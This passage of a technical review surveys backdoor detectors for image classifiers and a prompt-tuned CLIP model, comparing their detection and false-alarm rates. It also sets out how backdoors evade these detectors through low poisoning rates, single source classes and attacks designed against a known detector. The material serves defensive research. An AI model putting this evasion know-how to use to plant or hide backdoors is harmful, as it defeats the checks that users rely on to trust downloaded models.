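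Then it searches for a change to the images that leaves the selected features alone and alters the rest as much as possible. Neither step uses a target class, so the defender does not need a separate search for each class.

*BAN* (2024) identifies a flaw in the first step. Nothing limits the size of the mask, and a mask of all ones makes the formula's value very low, because the network receives every feature in the first term, so it can classify the picture correctly, and receives only zeros in the second. This mask labels every feature as ordinary and leaves none for the backdoor. *BAN* replaces the step with a version that constrains the mask.

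Detectors that don't assume a trigger type can still reconstruct the trigger poorly. In a CIFAR-10 test in *REFINE* (2025), BTI-DBF recovered a BadNets patch well, but its reconstruction of a blended trigger was very different from the real one. A detector can still identify a backdoored model using the wrong pattern, as Neural Cleanse often does, but a repair based on that pattern may leave the backdoor in place. False alarms are a more basic problem for detection. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) found that the published version of BTI-DBF flagged every clean model.

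### Removing the ordinary features of a class

Yang and colleagues also use ordinary features, but to improve existing detectors. In MM-BD, a clean class with distinctive features can score as high as the target class, making the target hard to identify. The target's score comes from both the trigger and the class's own features, while a clean class's score comes only from its own features. Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) keeps the search from using those features, so the clean classes should lose most of their score and the target should keep the part that comes from the trigger.

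The linear case shows the mechanism. Suppose a detector looks for the input y of length 1 that gives class k the highest logit, w_k · y. The best choice points in the same direction as w_k, and the score is the length of w_k. Yang and colleagues assume that the weights of a clean class are a weighted sum of its own training pictures, and that the target's weights also contain a multiple of a poisoned picture b:

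w_k = Σ γᵢ yᵢ for a clean class

w_t = Σ γᵢ yᵢ + α b for the target class

Now the detector must also keep y perpendicular to every clean training picture of the class it is examining. For a clean class, w_k · y is then a sum of zeros, so the score is 0. For the target class, only the component of αb perpendicular to the target's clean pictures remains, and the score is its length.

In a three-dimensional example, the clean pictures of "dog" all lie along the second axis, and the weights for "dog" are (0, 6, 0). The clean pictures of "aeroplane", the target, all lie along the first axis, and the weights for "aeroplane" are (4, 0, 3), where the 3 comes from the backdoor. Without the extra condition, "dog" scores 6 and "aeroplane" scores 5, so a detector that looks for the highest score picks the wrong class. With the condition, "dog" scores 0 and "aeroplane" scores 3.

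The assumptions are stronger than they look. Yang and colleagues give the multiclass perceptron as one example, but its usual training also subtracts misclassified pictures of other classes from a class's weights, so a clean class would keep some of its score. In CIFAR-10, the pictures of one class may also well cover every direction, because there are 5,000 training pictures per class but only 3,072 values per picture. No input would then be at right angles to all of them, and the target's score would vanish too.

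For real networks, CSO therefore uses a penalty instead of a strict condition. It needs a few clean pictures of each class, ten in the experiments. From these it learns a mask that selects the class's ordinary features, using the same kind of formula as BTI-DBF but separately for each class. It then changes MM-BD's search to

minimise −margin(t, z) + λ × C(z)

where z is the input and C(z) is the average cosine similarity between the features of z and the selected features of the clean pictures. The cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. CSO counts negative values as 0, because an input that is unlike the class does not need a penalty.

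Yang and colleagues set the penalty's λ to 400 for MM-BD. Values from 200 to 800 gave similar results on CIFAR-10, while 100 was too low. They added the same penalty to Neural Cleanse and PT-RED, but these two still make assumptions about how the trigger is added to the picture. With the penalty, MM-BD still assumes no trigger type, but it requires clean pictures.

CSO could have trouble with a trigger that resembles the target class, because the penalty would suppress the trigger's features too. The mask formula also doesn't limit the mask's size, the same omission that *BAN* found in BTI-DBF. The consequences are probably milder in CSO, because even if the mask selected every feature, the penalty would still discourage inputs that resemble clean pictures of the class.

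### TRODO: confidence in meaningless pictures

MM-BD needs one class to stand out, so backdoors with many targets are difficult for it. TRODO, a method that Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, introduced, ignores which class the model chooses. It measures how easily the model becomes confident about pictures that belong to none of its classes:

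1. Distort clean pictures so heavily that they no longer show a recognisable object. Each picture gets three distortions in random order.
2. Record the model's highest softmax probability for each distorted picture.
3. Use ten steps of PGD to raise that probability, within a limit on the Euclidean size of the change.
4. Average the increase over all the pictures, and flag the model if it exceeds a threshold.

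Mirzaei and colleagues expect poisoned training to create "blind spots", regions far from any real picture where the model is still confident. In a backdoored model, a small perturbation should often push a distorted picture into a blind spot. As evidence, they found that adding real triggers to pictures of random noise raised backdoored models' confidence much more than a clean model's.

They also prove that, for linear classifiers and a linear approximation of two-layer networks, a poisoned model's sensitivity to small perturbations grows at least in proportion to the share of poisoned pictures multiplied by the size of the trigger. Faint triggers and low poisoning rates should therefore leave a weaker signal, as in the linear result of Niu and colleagues.

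A defender without clean pictures can use TRODO-Zero, a version that works with distorted pictures from a public dataset. Both versions need a clean reference model, which the defender uses to set the PGD limit and the threshold. The limit is the smallest change that raises the reference model's average confidence to 0.5. With ten classes, its confidence in a meaningless picture starts at about 0.1. To set the threshold, the defender log-transforms the reference model's confidence increases and fits a normal distribution to the results.

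Mirzaei and colleagues tested eight attacks on five datasets, including CIFAR-10, GTSRB and MNIST. For each dataset and each kind of target, they had 160 backdoored and 160 clean models. They repeated the tests with adversarially trained models, which learn from correctly labeled, perturbed pictures. The table gives the average percentage of correct verdicts, first for ordinary training and then for adversarial training. FreeEagle searches for a class that hidden features can activate unusually strongly. UMD detects backdoors with several source and target classes.

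| Detector | One target class | Every class a target |
|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | 79 / 62 | 49 / 37 |
| FreeEagle | 76 / 72 | 59 / 55 |
| UMD | 75 / 58 | 76 / 58 |
| TRODO-Zero | 79 / 77 | 79 / 79 |
| TRODO | 91 / 87 | 88 / 86 |

For models with one target class, TRODO's accuracy fell from 90.7% with ordinary training to 87.3% with adversarial training. TRODO-Zero's fell from 79.4% to 77.0%, and MM-BD's from 79.3% to 62.1%. Half the models were clean, so a detector that never flagged anything would score 50%.

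Mirzaei and colleagues explain TRODO's small loss by noting that adversarial training teaches a model to resist perturbations of ordinary pictures but leaves it vulnerable when the picture comes from outside the training distribution. A2P perturbs ordinary pictures, so an attacker might make its probes much less effective by training the model adversarially. The A2P tests did not include adversarially trained models.

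It is hard to interpret Neural Cleanse's score of 23% on ordinary models in which every class was a target, because reversing all its verdicts would have given 77%. Perhaps a verdict counted as correct only if it also identified the right target class. TRODO's results are combined accuracies, so they do not show how many of its errors were false alarms.

TRODO's accuracy also depends on its settings. For CIFAR-10 models, it was 91% with Tiny-ImageNet as the source of distorted pictures and reference data, 97% with STL-10, and 79% with Fashion-MNIST, which contains grey pictures of clothes. Accuracy also changed with the target confidence. On MNIST, it was 91% at the 0.5 that TRODO uses, but 75% at 0.3 and 76% at 0.7. It varied without a clear trend on the other datasets too, and 0.5 was the best of seven values on four of the five datasets. Mirzaei and colleagues may therefore have benefited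 from a value that happened to suit their test models.

TRODO was also tested on TrojAI's public collection of models, whose triggers include pixel patterns and image filters. Its accuracy was between 77% and 86% in the first five rounds and 61% in round 11, while MM-BD scored between 51% and 73%. K-Arm, a trigger-inversion method, beat TRODO in three of the first five rounds, with 91% against 86% in the first, so a method that assumes a trigger type can still be more accurate when the attacks suit it. K-Arm took up to 29 minutes per model, while TRODO took about two to three minutes in those rounds.

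### DFBScanner: reading the last layer

All these searches run the network many times. DFBScanner, which Yu and colleagues introduced in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, never runs it. It only inspects the weights of the last layer, which computes each class's logit from the features f(x):

z_i = w_i · f(x) + b_i

Here w_i contains the weights of class i, and b_i, its bias, is a constant. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for a poisoned picture x̃ is

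(p_t − 1) f(x̃) for w_t, and p_t − 1 for b_t

where p_t is the probability that the model currently gives the target class. It is always below 1, so training on the picture pushes w_t in the direction of the picture's features and raises b_t. The push is strongest early on, before the network has learned the backdoor.

This shows up differently depending on the network and the trigger. In some of the models Yu and colleagues examined, the target class had the largest average weight. In a ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, the target class had a normal-looking average weight but the largest bias of any class. In a GoogLeNet with a blended trigger, the target class's median weight was ordinary, but the upper quartile of its weights was the highest of any class.

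DFBScanner computes 62 indicators for each class, including the average and spread of its weights, its bias and how much its weights resemble those of other classes. Some versions of each indicator measure how far the class lies from the rest. DFBScanner averages a selection of these into one score per class and compares the list of scores with the average list from clean models. If the cosine similarity is too low, it flags the model and names the class with the highest score as the target.

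The fastest version takes about one millisecond per model on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to load the weights. It uses a separate selection of indicators for every combination of dataset and network design. Using all 62 indicators takes 0.7 seconds on average.

Before DFBScanner could scan quickly, Yu and colleagues had to train 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to select its indicators and thresholds. The backdoored models used triggers from known attacks, so DFBScanner learns from examples of backdoors even though it does not model how a trigger enters a picture. Its 97% detection rate applies to the datasets and network designs they used for this preparation.

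A defender with an unfamiliar task would first have to train clean models with the same list of classes, because DFBScanner compares scores for individual classes. The MM-BD paper notes that the defender could then use one of those clean models instead. DFBScanner makes more sense for a model-sharing platform that has to check thousands of models trained for a few common tasks.

### Flagging single pictures

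Other detectors screen each incoming picture instead of the model itself. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, present such a method, called TRIM, that needs only the model's predictions. It works as follows:

1. Divide the picture into regions with a general-purpose segmentation program, and ignore regions that cover more than 25% of it.
2. Repaint one region at a time to match its surroundings, and ask the model to classify the result.
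3. Mark every region whose removal changes the model's answer.
4. Repaint all the marked regions in the original picture and use the model's new answer.

In tests with five kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the average attack success rate from 97.9% to 3.8%. Attacks with input-aware triggers still worked 16.3% of the time. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 91.9% to 85.8%, probably because removing part of a real object can also change the classifier's answer.

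Despite the paper's title, the main tests used triggers of 3 × 3 pixels, with an additional test at 7 × 7. The blended trigger was small too. TRIM would probably miss a faint pattern over the whole picture, because such a pattern has no separate region to repaint and TRIM ignores large regions. On larger photographs, the high-quality version takes about 5.9 seconds to repaint a region, which is too slow for many uses, while a simpler method takes 0.02 seconds.

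*Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an older test that flags an image if adding a perturbation doesn't change the model's prediction. The test uses 300 clean images to compute one universal perturbation that makes the model misclassify most images, then adds it to each incoming image. The prediction for a clean image usually changes, but a trigger is strong enough to keep the model's prediction on the target class.

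They describe transparency as a scale from 0%, an opaque trigger, to 90%, an almost invisible one, but they tested only four values:

| Transparency | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.8% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| 60% | 95.4% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| 80% | 99.4% | 96.3% | 99.1% |

These are the shares of triggered pictures that the test flagged. The standard triggers were small, such as a 4 × 4 square, and the test also flagged over 98% of pictures with squares from 2 × 2 to 6 × 6. The results therefore give little evidence of how well the test detects triggers blended over the whole picture, or triggers with the transparencies of 0.9 and 0.95 used in the A2P tests.

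Computing a separate perturbation for each picture worked less well. If a picture carries a trigger, PGD perturbs the picture to steer the model's prediction away from the target class, and so attacks the trigger itself. A2P avoids this problem because it perturbs only clean pictures.

The test also flagged 10.2% of clean pictures on CIFAR-10, 9.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 1.2% on GTSRB. On the two datasets with ten classes, this is close to the share of pictures that belong to the target class. This is probably because the universal perturbation uses the backdoor to push most pictures into the target class, so the predicted class doesn't change for pictures that already belong there. If one in 1,000 incoming CIFAR-10 pictures had a trigger, the test would flag about 100 clean pictures for every triggered one.

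Xue and colleagues treat a flagged picture as evidence that the model has a backdoor. But they tested only backdoored models, and a clean model's answer would also stay the same for some pictures, so the test's false-alarm rate for clean models is unknown.

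## Do the detectors hold up on other models, weaker backdoors and informed attackers?

Most of these detectors did well in the papers that introduced them but much worse in comparisons from December 2025 and May 2026, which used harder conditions. The original tests usually had many poisoned images, a few network designs and an attacker who had not prepared for the detector. In the A2P tests, for example, every backdoored model had a poisoning rate of 10%.

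### Fewer poisoned pictures

Yang and colleagues looked for the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked about 90% of the time. For a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 this was 0.1%, or 50 of the 50,000 training images, while WaNet's warp needed 5%. They trained ten clean models and ten for each attack, and ran every detector five times on each model with different random seeds. Each figure below comes from 50 trials on only ten models, so a single model may account for a gap of ten percentage points.

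The second column shows how often each detector correctly passed a clean model. The other columns give detection rates, first for triggers that work on all nine other classes and then for triggers with one source class. A detection counts only if the detector names the correct target. All figures are percentages:

| Detector | Clean models passed | BadNets patch | Chessboard | WaNet | Input-aware | BppAttack |
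|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72 | 90 / 94 | 100 / 70 | 26 / 0 | 44 / 28 | 0 / 0 |
| PT-RED | 62 | 0 / 10 | 100 / 100 | 46 / 10 | 4 / 40 | 10 / 0 |
| UNICORN | 52 | 54 / 80 | 52 / 28 | 56 / 18 | 34 / 28 | 40 / 54 |
| BTI-DBF | 0 | 72 / 84 | 100 / 86 | 34 / 24 | 32 / 60 | 6 / 46 |
| MM-BD | 86 | 82 / 66 | 100 / 32 | 90 / 0 | 76 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| MM-BD with CSO | 96 | 92 / 96 | 100 / 78 | 88 / 20 | 84 / 48 | 36 / 36 |

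UNICORN found 54% of the BadNets models with nine source classes, whereas its creators reported 95% at a poisoning rate of 5%. It also flagged 48% of the clean models. The 54% is still better than guessing, which would name the right class a tenth of the time. BTI-DBF flagged every clean model, so its detection rates mainly show how often it picks the right class.

A backdoor that needs few poisoned pictures can still be strong. With 1% poisoning and nine source classes, the BppAttack trigger worked 99.6% of the time, yet MM-BD detected none of these models. A backdoor can therefore work almost perfectly without giving its target class an unusual margin. In the MM-BD paper's clean-label tests, by contrast, detection improved along with the attack success rate.

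Yang and colleagues then raised the poisoning rate to 10% for four attacks. Each cell gives the detection rate at the lower rate and then at 10%:

| Attack | Lower poisoning rate | MM-BD | MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 5% | 90 / 98 | 88 / 96 |
| Input-aware | 5% | 76 / 88 | 84 / 96 |
| Clean-label | 5% | 30 / 78 | 76 / 100 |
| BppAttack | 1% | 0 / 66 | 36 / 88 |

Both versions of MM-BD improved on every attack, so the low poisoning rate explains many of the misses in the first table. For the same reason, A2P's detection rates may not hold against an attacker who poisons only a few dozen pictures.

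### One source class

Seven of the attacks come in versions with nine source classes and with one. They are the five in the first table, a single pixel and a blended 3 × 3 patch. With one source class instead of nine, the average detection rate over these seven fell from 78% to 33% for MM-BD, from 63% to 47% for Neural Cleanse, and from 86% to 66% for MM-BD with CSO.

Some detectors did no worse. PT-RED stayed at 50%, which makes sense for a method that searches each pair of classes separately, and BTI-DBF rose from 63% to 68%. The two versions of some attacks used different poisoning rates, which makes the comparison less clear. But both versions of WaNet used a rate of 5%, and MM-BD still fell from 90% to zero on that attack.

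Detection also depends on how strictly a backdoor is limited to its source class. A network that learns to misclassify cats with a trigger often misclassifies dogs and trucks with the same trigger, which Yang and colleagues call collateral damage. Neural Cleanse relies on this side effect because it looks for a pattern that works on pictures from every class. With one source class, the BadNets trigger also sent 54% of pictures from the other classes to the target, and Neural Cleanse found 94% of the models. Input-aware triggers sent 26% of those pictures to the target, and Neural Cleanse found 28% of the models. For WaNet and BppAttack, the collateral damage was below 4%, and Neural Cleanse found none of the models.

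Yang and colleagues also trained BadNets models in which the trigger had less effect on images from outside its source class. As this collateral damage fell from 54% to 12%, the detection rate of MM-BD with CSO fell from 96% to 46%. The trigger still worked 89% of the time on its source class.

Adding CSO helps less against some triggers than others. On a 40-class version of Tiny-ImageNet, MM-BD with CSO found 98% of BadNets models and all WaNet models, but only 28% of input-aware ones. MM-BD alone found none of the input-aware models.

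### More network designs

Yu and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models. It covered four datasets, twelve network designs and ten attacks, nearly all at a 10% poisoning rate. They created DFBScanner, one of the detectors in the comparison, so they had a stake in the result.

The detector DQ flags a class whose last-layer weights have an unusually high average. Another detector, BARBIE, measures how the classes compete in the later layers.

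| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| DF-TND | 22.4% | 10.5% |
| FreeEagle | 37.9% | 12.4% |
| MM-BD | 38.7% | 21.4% |
| FeatureRE | 43.7% | 12.9% |
| Neural Cleanse | 45.3% (58.3% from its rows) | 13.8% |
| DQ | 64.1% | 11.4% |
| BARBIE | 87.9% | 59.1% |
| DFBScanner | 97.2% | 1.0% |

The published total for Neural Cleanse, 45.3%, does not match its results by dataset. It detected 100% of 20 backdoored models on MNIST, 52.8% of 180 on CIFAR-10, 54.2% of 720 on GTSRB and 69.6% of 280 on Tiny-ImageNet, which comes to 700 of 1,200, or 58.3%. The other detectors' totals agree with their rows, apart from a small difference for BARBIE, so the 45.3% is probably a mistake. If so, Neural Cleanse did better than FeatureRE, MM-BD and FreeEagle, which make fewer assumptions about the trigger. GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, supplied 60% of the backdoored models, so the totals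 mostly reflect results on traffic signs.

DQ only compares one average per class, which takes a fraction of a millisecond, yet it found more backdoors than every detector except BARBIE and DFBScanner. But it was unreliable. On MNIST it found only 15% of the backdoors and flagged 45.5% of the clean models. BARBIE's high detection rate means little because it also flagged more than half of all clean models. Yu and colleagues suspect that BARBIE could not handle the variety among clean models trained from different random starting points.

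MM-BD had done much better in its creators' tests, and Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the few network designs used there. Their additional test with patches of various shapes, sizes and positions supports this. The table shows how many backdoored models MM-BD detected:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | 28 of 32 | 17 of 40 |
| Small six-layer network | 14 of 32 | 34 of 40 |
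| GoogLeNet | 2 of 32 | 7 of 40 |
| ResNet-18 | 8 of 32 | 31 of 40 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 15 of 32 | 38 of 40 |

Network design cannot be the whole explanation, though. On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, MM-BD found 25% of the patch backdoors here but 82% in tests by Yang and colleagues, who poisoned a hundredth as many pictures. Two of the three researchers in Yang's group also helped create MM-BD. The two groups used different patches and training algorithms, and either could affect the margins. A published detection rate may therefore depend on training details that a defender cannot learn from a downloaded model.

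Yang and colleagues tested two other architectures on CIFAR-10, using BadNets patches and one source class. MM-BD detected 68% of the backdoors in VGG-16 networks and 42% in vision transformers. Adding CSO raised these rates to 92% and 78%. They report no false-alarm rates for either architecture.

Yu and colleagues also tested backdoors that an attacker inserts directly into a trained model's weights. MM-BD found almost none of the backdoors from one such method and 17 of 40 from a group of other methods. This fits the idea that MM-BD detects overfitting to the trigger, because these networks were never trained on poisoned images. DFBScanner found all of these backdoors and flagged none of the matching clean models.

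DFBScanner normally needs a set of example models to choose its settings. Yu and colleagues also tested it without these examples, by comparing the models in a collection with each other and flagging those that differed from the rest. With three backdoored models for each combination of network and dataset, this method flagged 51 of the 54 backdoored models and none of the 382 clean ones. It requires many models for the same task, most of them clean.

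### When every class is a target

An outlier test needs most classes to be clean. Suppose a detector gives nine clean classes scores between 18 and 22, and the target class a score of 60:

18, 19, 19, 20, 20, 20, 21, 21, 22, 60

The median is 20 and the median absolute deviation is 1, so the target's anomaly index is 40 / 1.4826, or 27. If every class is a target, all ten scores may rise:

58, 58, 59, 59, 60, 60, 61, 61, 62, 62

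Now the highest index is only 2 / 1.4826, or 1.3. The backdoor has raised every score, but no class stands out. MM-BD has the same problem because its gamma distribution estimates what is normal from the model's other classes. This explains why its accuracy fell from 79% to 49% when Mirzaei and colleagues made every class a target.

The scores can still be useful if the defender knows what scores to expect from clean models. In the MM-BD paper, Wang and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 models in which every class was a target, each with a different source class and its own patch, and compared their margins with those of ten clean models. The margins separated target classes from clean ones almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.247 out of a possible 0.25 for false-alarm rates up to 25%. But a defender would have to set the threshold using clean models or other knowledge of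 the task, and MM-BD assumes that no clean models are available.

DFBScanner already compares each model with clean ones. It flagged all 120 models that Yu and colleagues trained with every class as a target, across ten attacks, six network designs and two datasets.

Several triggers are much easier to detect when they share the same target. Yang and colleagues tested models with ten triggers, all for one target class. MM-BD detected 90% of these models, and 98% with CSO, because one class still stood out.

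An attacker can target every class by poisoning only a few pictures in each. Schneider and colleagues note that most poisoning attacks change more than 0.1% of the training set to reach a single target. They attacked all 1,000 ImageNet classes with only slightly more, roughly two pictures per class, so a detector would have to find a faint trace in each class with no clean class for comparison. They report that the attack withstood a broad set of defences. Imperceptible triggers can also work at a similar poisoning rate, with a success rate of up to 91.3% in *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

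### Clean models that look backdoored

Wang and colleagues tested how much uneven training data affects MM-BD by training clean models on 1,000 pictures from each of nine CIFAR-10 classes and a larger number of truck pictures. MM-BD passed the models with moderate imbalance but flagged those with severe imbalance as backdoored. The GTSRB classes also differ in size, which Wang and colleagues suspect caused some of MM-BD's false alarms on that dataset.

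MM-BD can detect a backdoor without the class imbalance that poisoning causes by adding pictures to the target class. Wang and colleagues tested it on a backdoored model whose training set had exactly 4,000 pictures per class, including the poisoned ones, and MM-BD flagged the model with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷.

However, a p-value that small does not prove there is a backdoor, because MM-BD measures how unusual a class's margin is, whatever the cause. Wang and colleagues also trained a model on clean pictures while deliberately increasing the margin of one class, though nobody would train an honest model this way. The model's accuracy was a normal 91.4%, but its p-value was 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, lower than that of the real backdoor.

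The defender can reduce false alarms by requiring a lower p-value. These are MM-BD's results on CIFAR-10:

| Limit for p | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.3% | 91.3% |
| 0.02 | 11.3% | 88.0% |
| 0.01 | 6.7% | 85.3% |
| 0.005 | 0% | 82.3% |

A limit of 0.02 should flag 2% of clean models, but it flagged more than 10%. The p-values are therefore useful for ranking models but too low to take literally. The strictest limit removed all false alarms but lowered the detection rate by nine percentage points, which would often be a good trade if backdoors are rare. However, Wang and colleagues found this limit using the models they tested, so it might not work as well on others.

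Distinctive features can also make a clean class stand out. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, adding CSO lowered false alarms in most cases. Each cell gives the false-alarm rate in per cent without CSO and then with it:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet (40 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 28 / 30 | 38 / 26 | 90 / 72 |
| PT-RED | 38 / 28 | 58 / 34 | 0 / 0 |
| MM-BD | 14 / 4 | 24 / 14 | 22 / 12 |

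MM-BD's false-alarm rate fell by ten points on every dataset. Neural Cleanse improved less and still flagged 72% of the clean Tiny-ImageNet models. Either CSO removes only some of the ordinary features, or Neural Cleanse has another problem, such as a search that gets stuck.

CSO depends on the clean pictures the defender has. With one picture per class instead of ten, MM-BD with CSO wrongly flagged 30% of clean CIFAR-10 models, but five per class reduced this to 8%. Mislabeling 30% of the pictures lowered the share of BadNets models it detected only from 96% to 90%. Yang and colleagues do not report how mislabeling affected the false alarm rate, and that rate would matter more to many defenders.

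### Attackers who know the detector

Several papers also test an attacker who knows how the detector works and trains a model to evade it. Wang and colleagues gave this attacker full control of the training. They tried one attack on MM-BD at three strengths, and the strongest evaded detection but moderately reduced the model's accuracy and the backdoor's success rate.

A more compute-intensive version of the attack worked better. It produced a model with 88.8% accuracy, a trigger that worked 96.0% of the time, and a p-value of 0.34, well above the limit of 0.05. A single pass of this training took 642 minutes, while all of ordinary training took 35. Wang and colleagues consider this an obstacle, but it would hardly stop a determined attacker. Their repair method still worked against the less compute-intensive attack, reducing its average success rate to 2.3%.

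TRODO's accuracy fell less in its own tests. With one target class and ordinary training, it dropped from 90.7% to 85.3% against one informed attack and to 87.1% against another. With every class as a target, it dropped from 87.5% to 82.7% and 75.9%, respectively. Mirzaei and colleagues report only one result per attack in each setting, not results for a range of attack strengths. MM-BD failed only at the strongest of three attack levels, so a stronger attack might reduce TRODO's accuracy further.

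Yang and colleagues tested MM-BD with CSO against a poisoning attack that makes clean and triggered pictures look similar inside the network, and it detected 98% of the poisoned models. They also designed a trigger that resembles the target class, which should be a hard case for CSO. The detection rate was 100% at blend ratios up to 0.5 and 90% at 0.8, where the trigger resembled the target class inside the network nearly as much as two genuine pictures of that class resemble each other.

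CSO did worse against two older attacks that also hide differences inside the network. It detected 60% of the models backdoored with one and 40% with the other, although MM-BD alone detected only 4% and 0%. Neither attacker had prepared for CSO. Wang and colleagues tested MM-BD against an attacker who controls the training and works directly against MM-BD's score, but Yang and colleagues did not run an equivalent test on CSO.

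DFBScanner failed most clearly. One informed attack reduced its detection rate to 65.0% on CIFAR-10 and 56.7% on GTSRB, and another reduced it to 11.7% and 2.5%. But the second attack also lowered the model's accuracy by two to three percentage points and the attack success rate by eight to nine points. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full knowledge of DFBScanner can easily evade it.

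The detectors' creators designed most of the informed attacks themselves and tried each one only on their own detector, so the tests do not show whether one model could evade several detectors at once. Detection also has theoretical limits. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, that some backdoors in pretrained image classifiers escape every efficient detector, even one with full access to the weights.

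If detection can fail, removing backdoors becomes more important. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes how TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, began by detecting backdoored models and later put more emphasis on repairing them. The report describes the programme's collections of test models as a standard in the field, but says that both detection and repair are difficult enough to need further research.

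### Backdoors in a tuned CLIP model

Many users now adapt a large existing model instead of training a classifier from scratch. CLIP, for example, has one network that turns pictures into lists of numbers and another that does the same for text. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's numbers with those for a phrase describing each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the closest match. Prompt tuning leaves both networks unchanged and trains only a small extra network, which produces part of the text input for each picture. An attacker who does the tuning can put a backdoor in this small network, where detectors that examine the two large ones will not find it.

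Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, built a detector for this case. It needs the model's weights and 1,000 unlabelled pictures that belong to none of the classes under examination. For up to 50 possible target classes, it does the following:

1. It searches for a single pattern that raises the class's margin on all the pictures. The pattern may change each pixel value by at most 4/255.
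2. It measures how often the pattern sends other pictures to the class, and records the average loss during the search.
3. It expresses both results in standard deviations from the average of all classes, and subtracts the loss from the success rate to get the class's score.
4. It flags the model if the highest score is at least two standard deviations above the average score.

CLIP-Inspector's approach is similar to A2P's first stage, which also makes changes of up to 4/255 across the whole image. But CLIP-Inspector targets each class in turn and uses the same pattern for every image.

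Jindal and colleagues tested 50 models, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten datasets. CLIP-Inspector correctly classified 47 of them (94%). Flagging every model as backdoored would have been right 80% of the time, so AUROC is more informative than accuracy here. CLIP-Inspector's AUROC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse and 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor, another trigger-inversion method. Jindal and colleagues had to adapt both Neural Cleanse and Pixel Backdoor to CLIP.

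CLIP-Inspector wrongly flagged one of the ten clean models, fewer than its threshold of two standard deviations would suggest. If the scores of a clean model's 50 classes were independent and normally distributed, the model would have a 68% chance of at least one score above that threshold. The clean models in this test must have produced unusually few high scores, and other clean models might not. Jindal and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold using a few models known to be clean or backdoored, if the defender has them.

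The false alarm was for a model that distinguishes types of aircraft, and the two missed backdoors were in models that classify textures and satellite pictures. Jindal and colleagues say the classes in these datasets are hard to tell apart and argue that nobody would bother to put a backdoor in such an inaccurate model. This argument is less convincing for the satellite pictures, where the tuned models averaged 89% accuracy on the classes they were trained on.

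The triggers in the four attacks were a faint pattern with the same 4/255 limit as the search, a blend, WaNet's warp, and a sparse, nearly invisible trigger. None was an opaque patch, so the main test does not show whether searching for a faint pattern over the whole picture can also reveal a patch backdoor in a CLIP model. In a smaller test, Jindal and colleagues put blended triggers in the large image network instead, and CLIP-Inspector still distinguished the clean models from the backdoored ones.

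CLIP-Inspector could still detect the backdoor when an informed attacker trained it to respond only to the exact trigger. This training also made the attack less reliable, lowering its average success rate from 98% to 64%. Retraining the model on correctly labelled pictures with the recovered pattern added reduced the average success rate of all the attacks from 84% to 6% without lowering accuracy. Unlike detection, this repair requires labelled pictures for the task.
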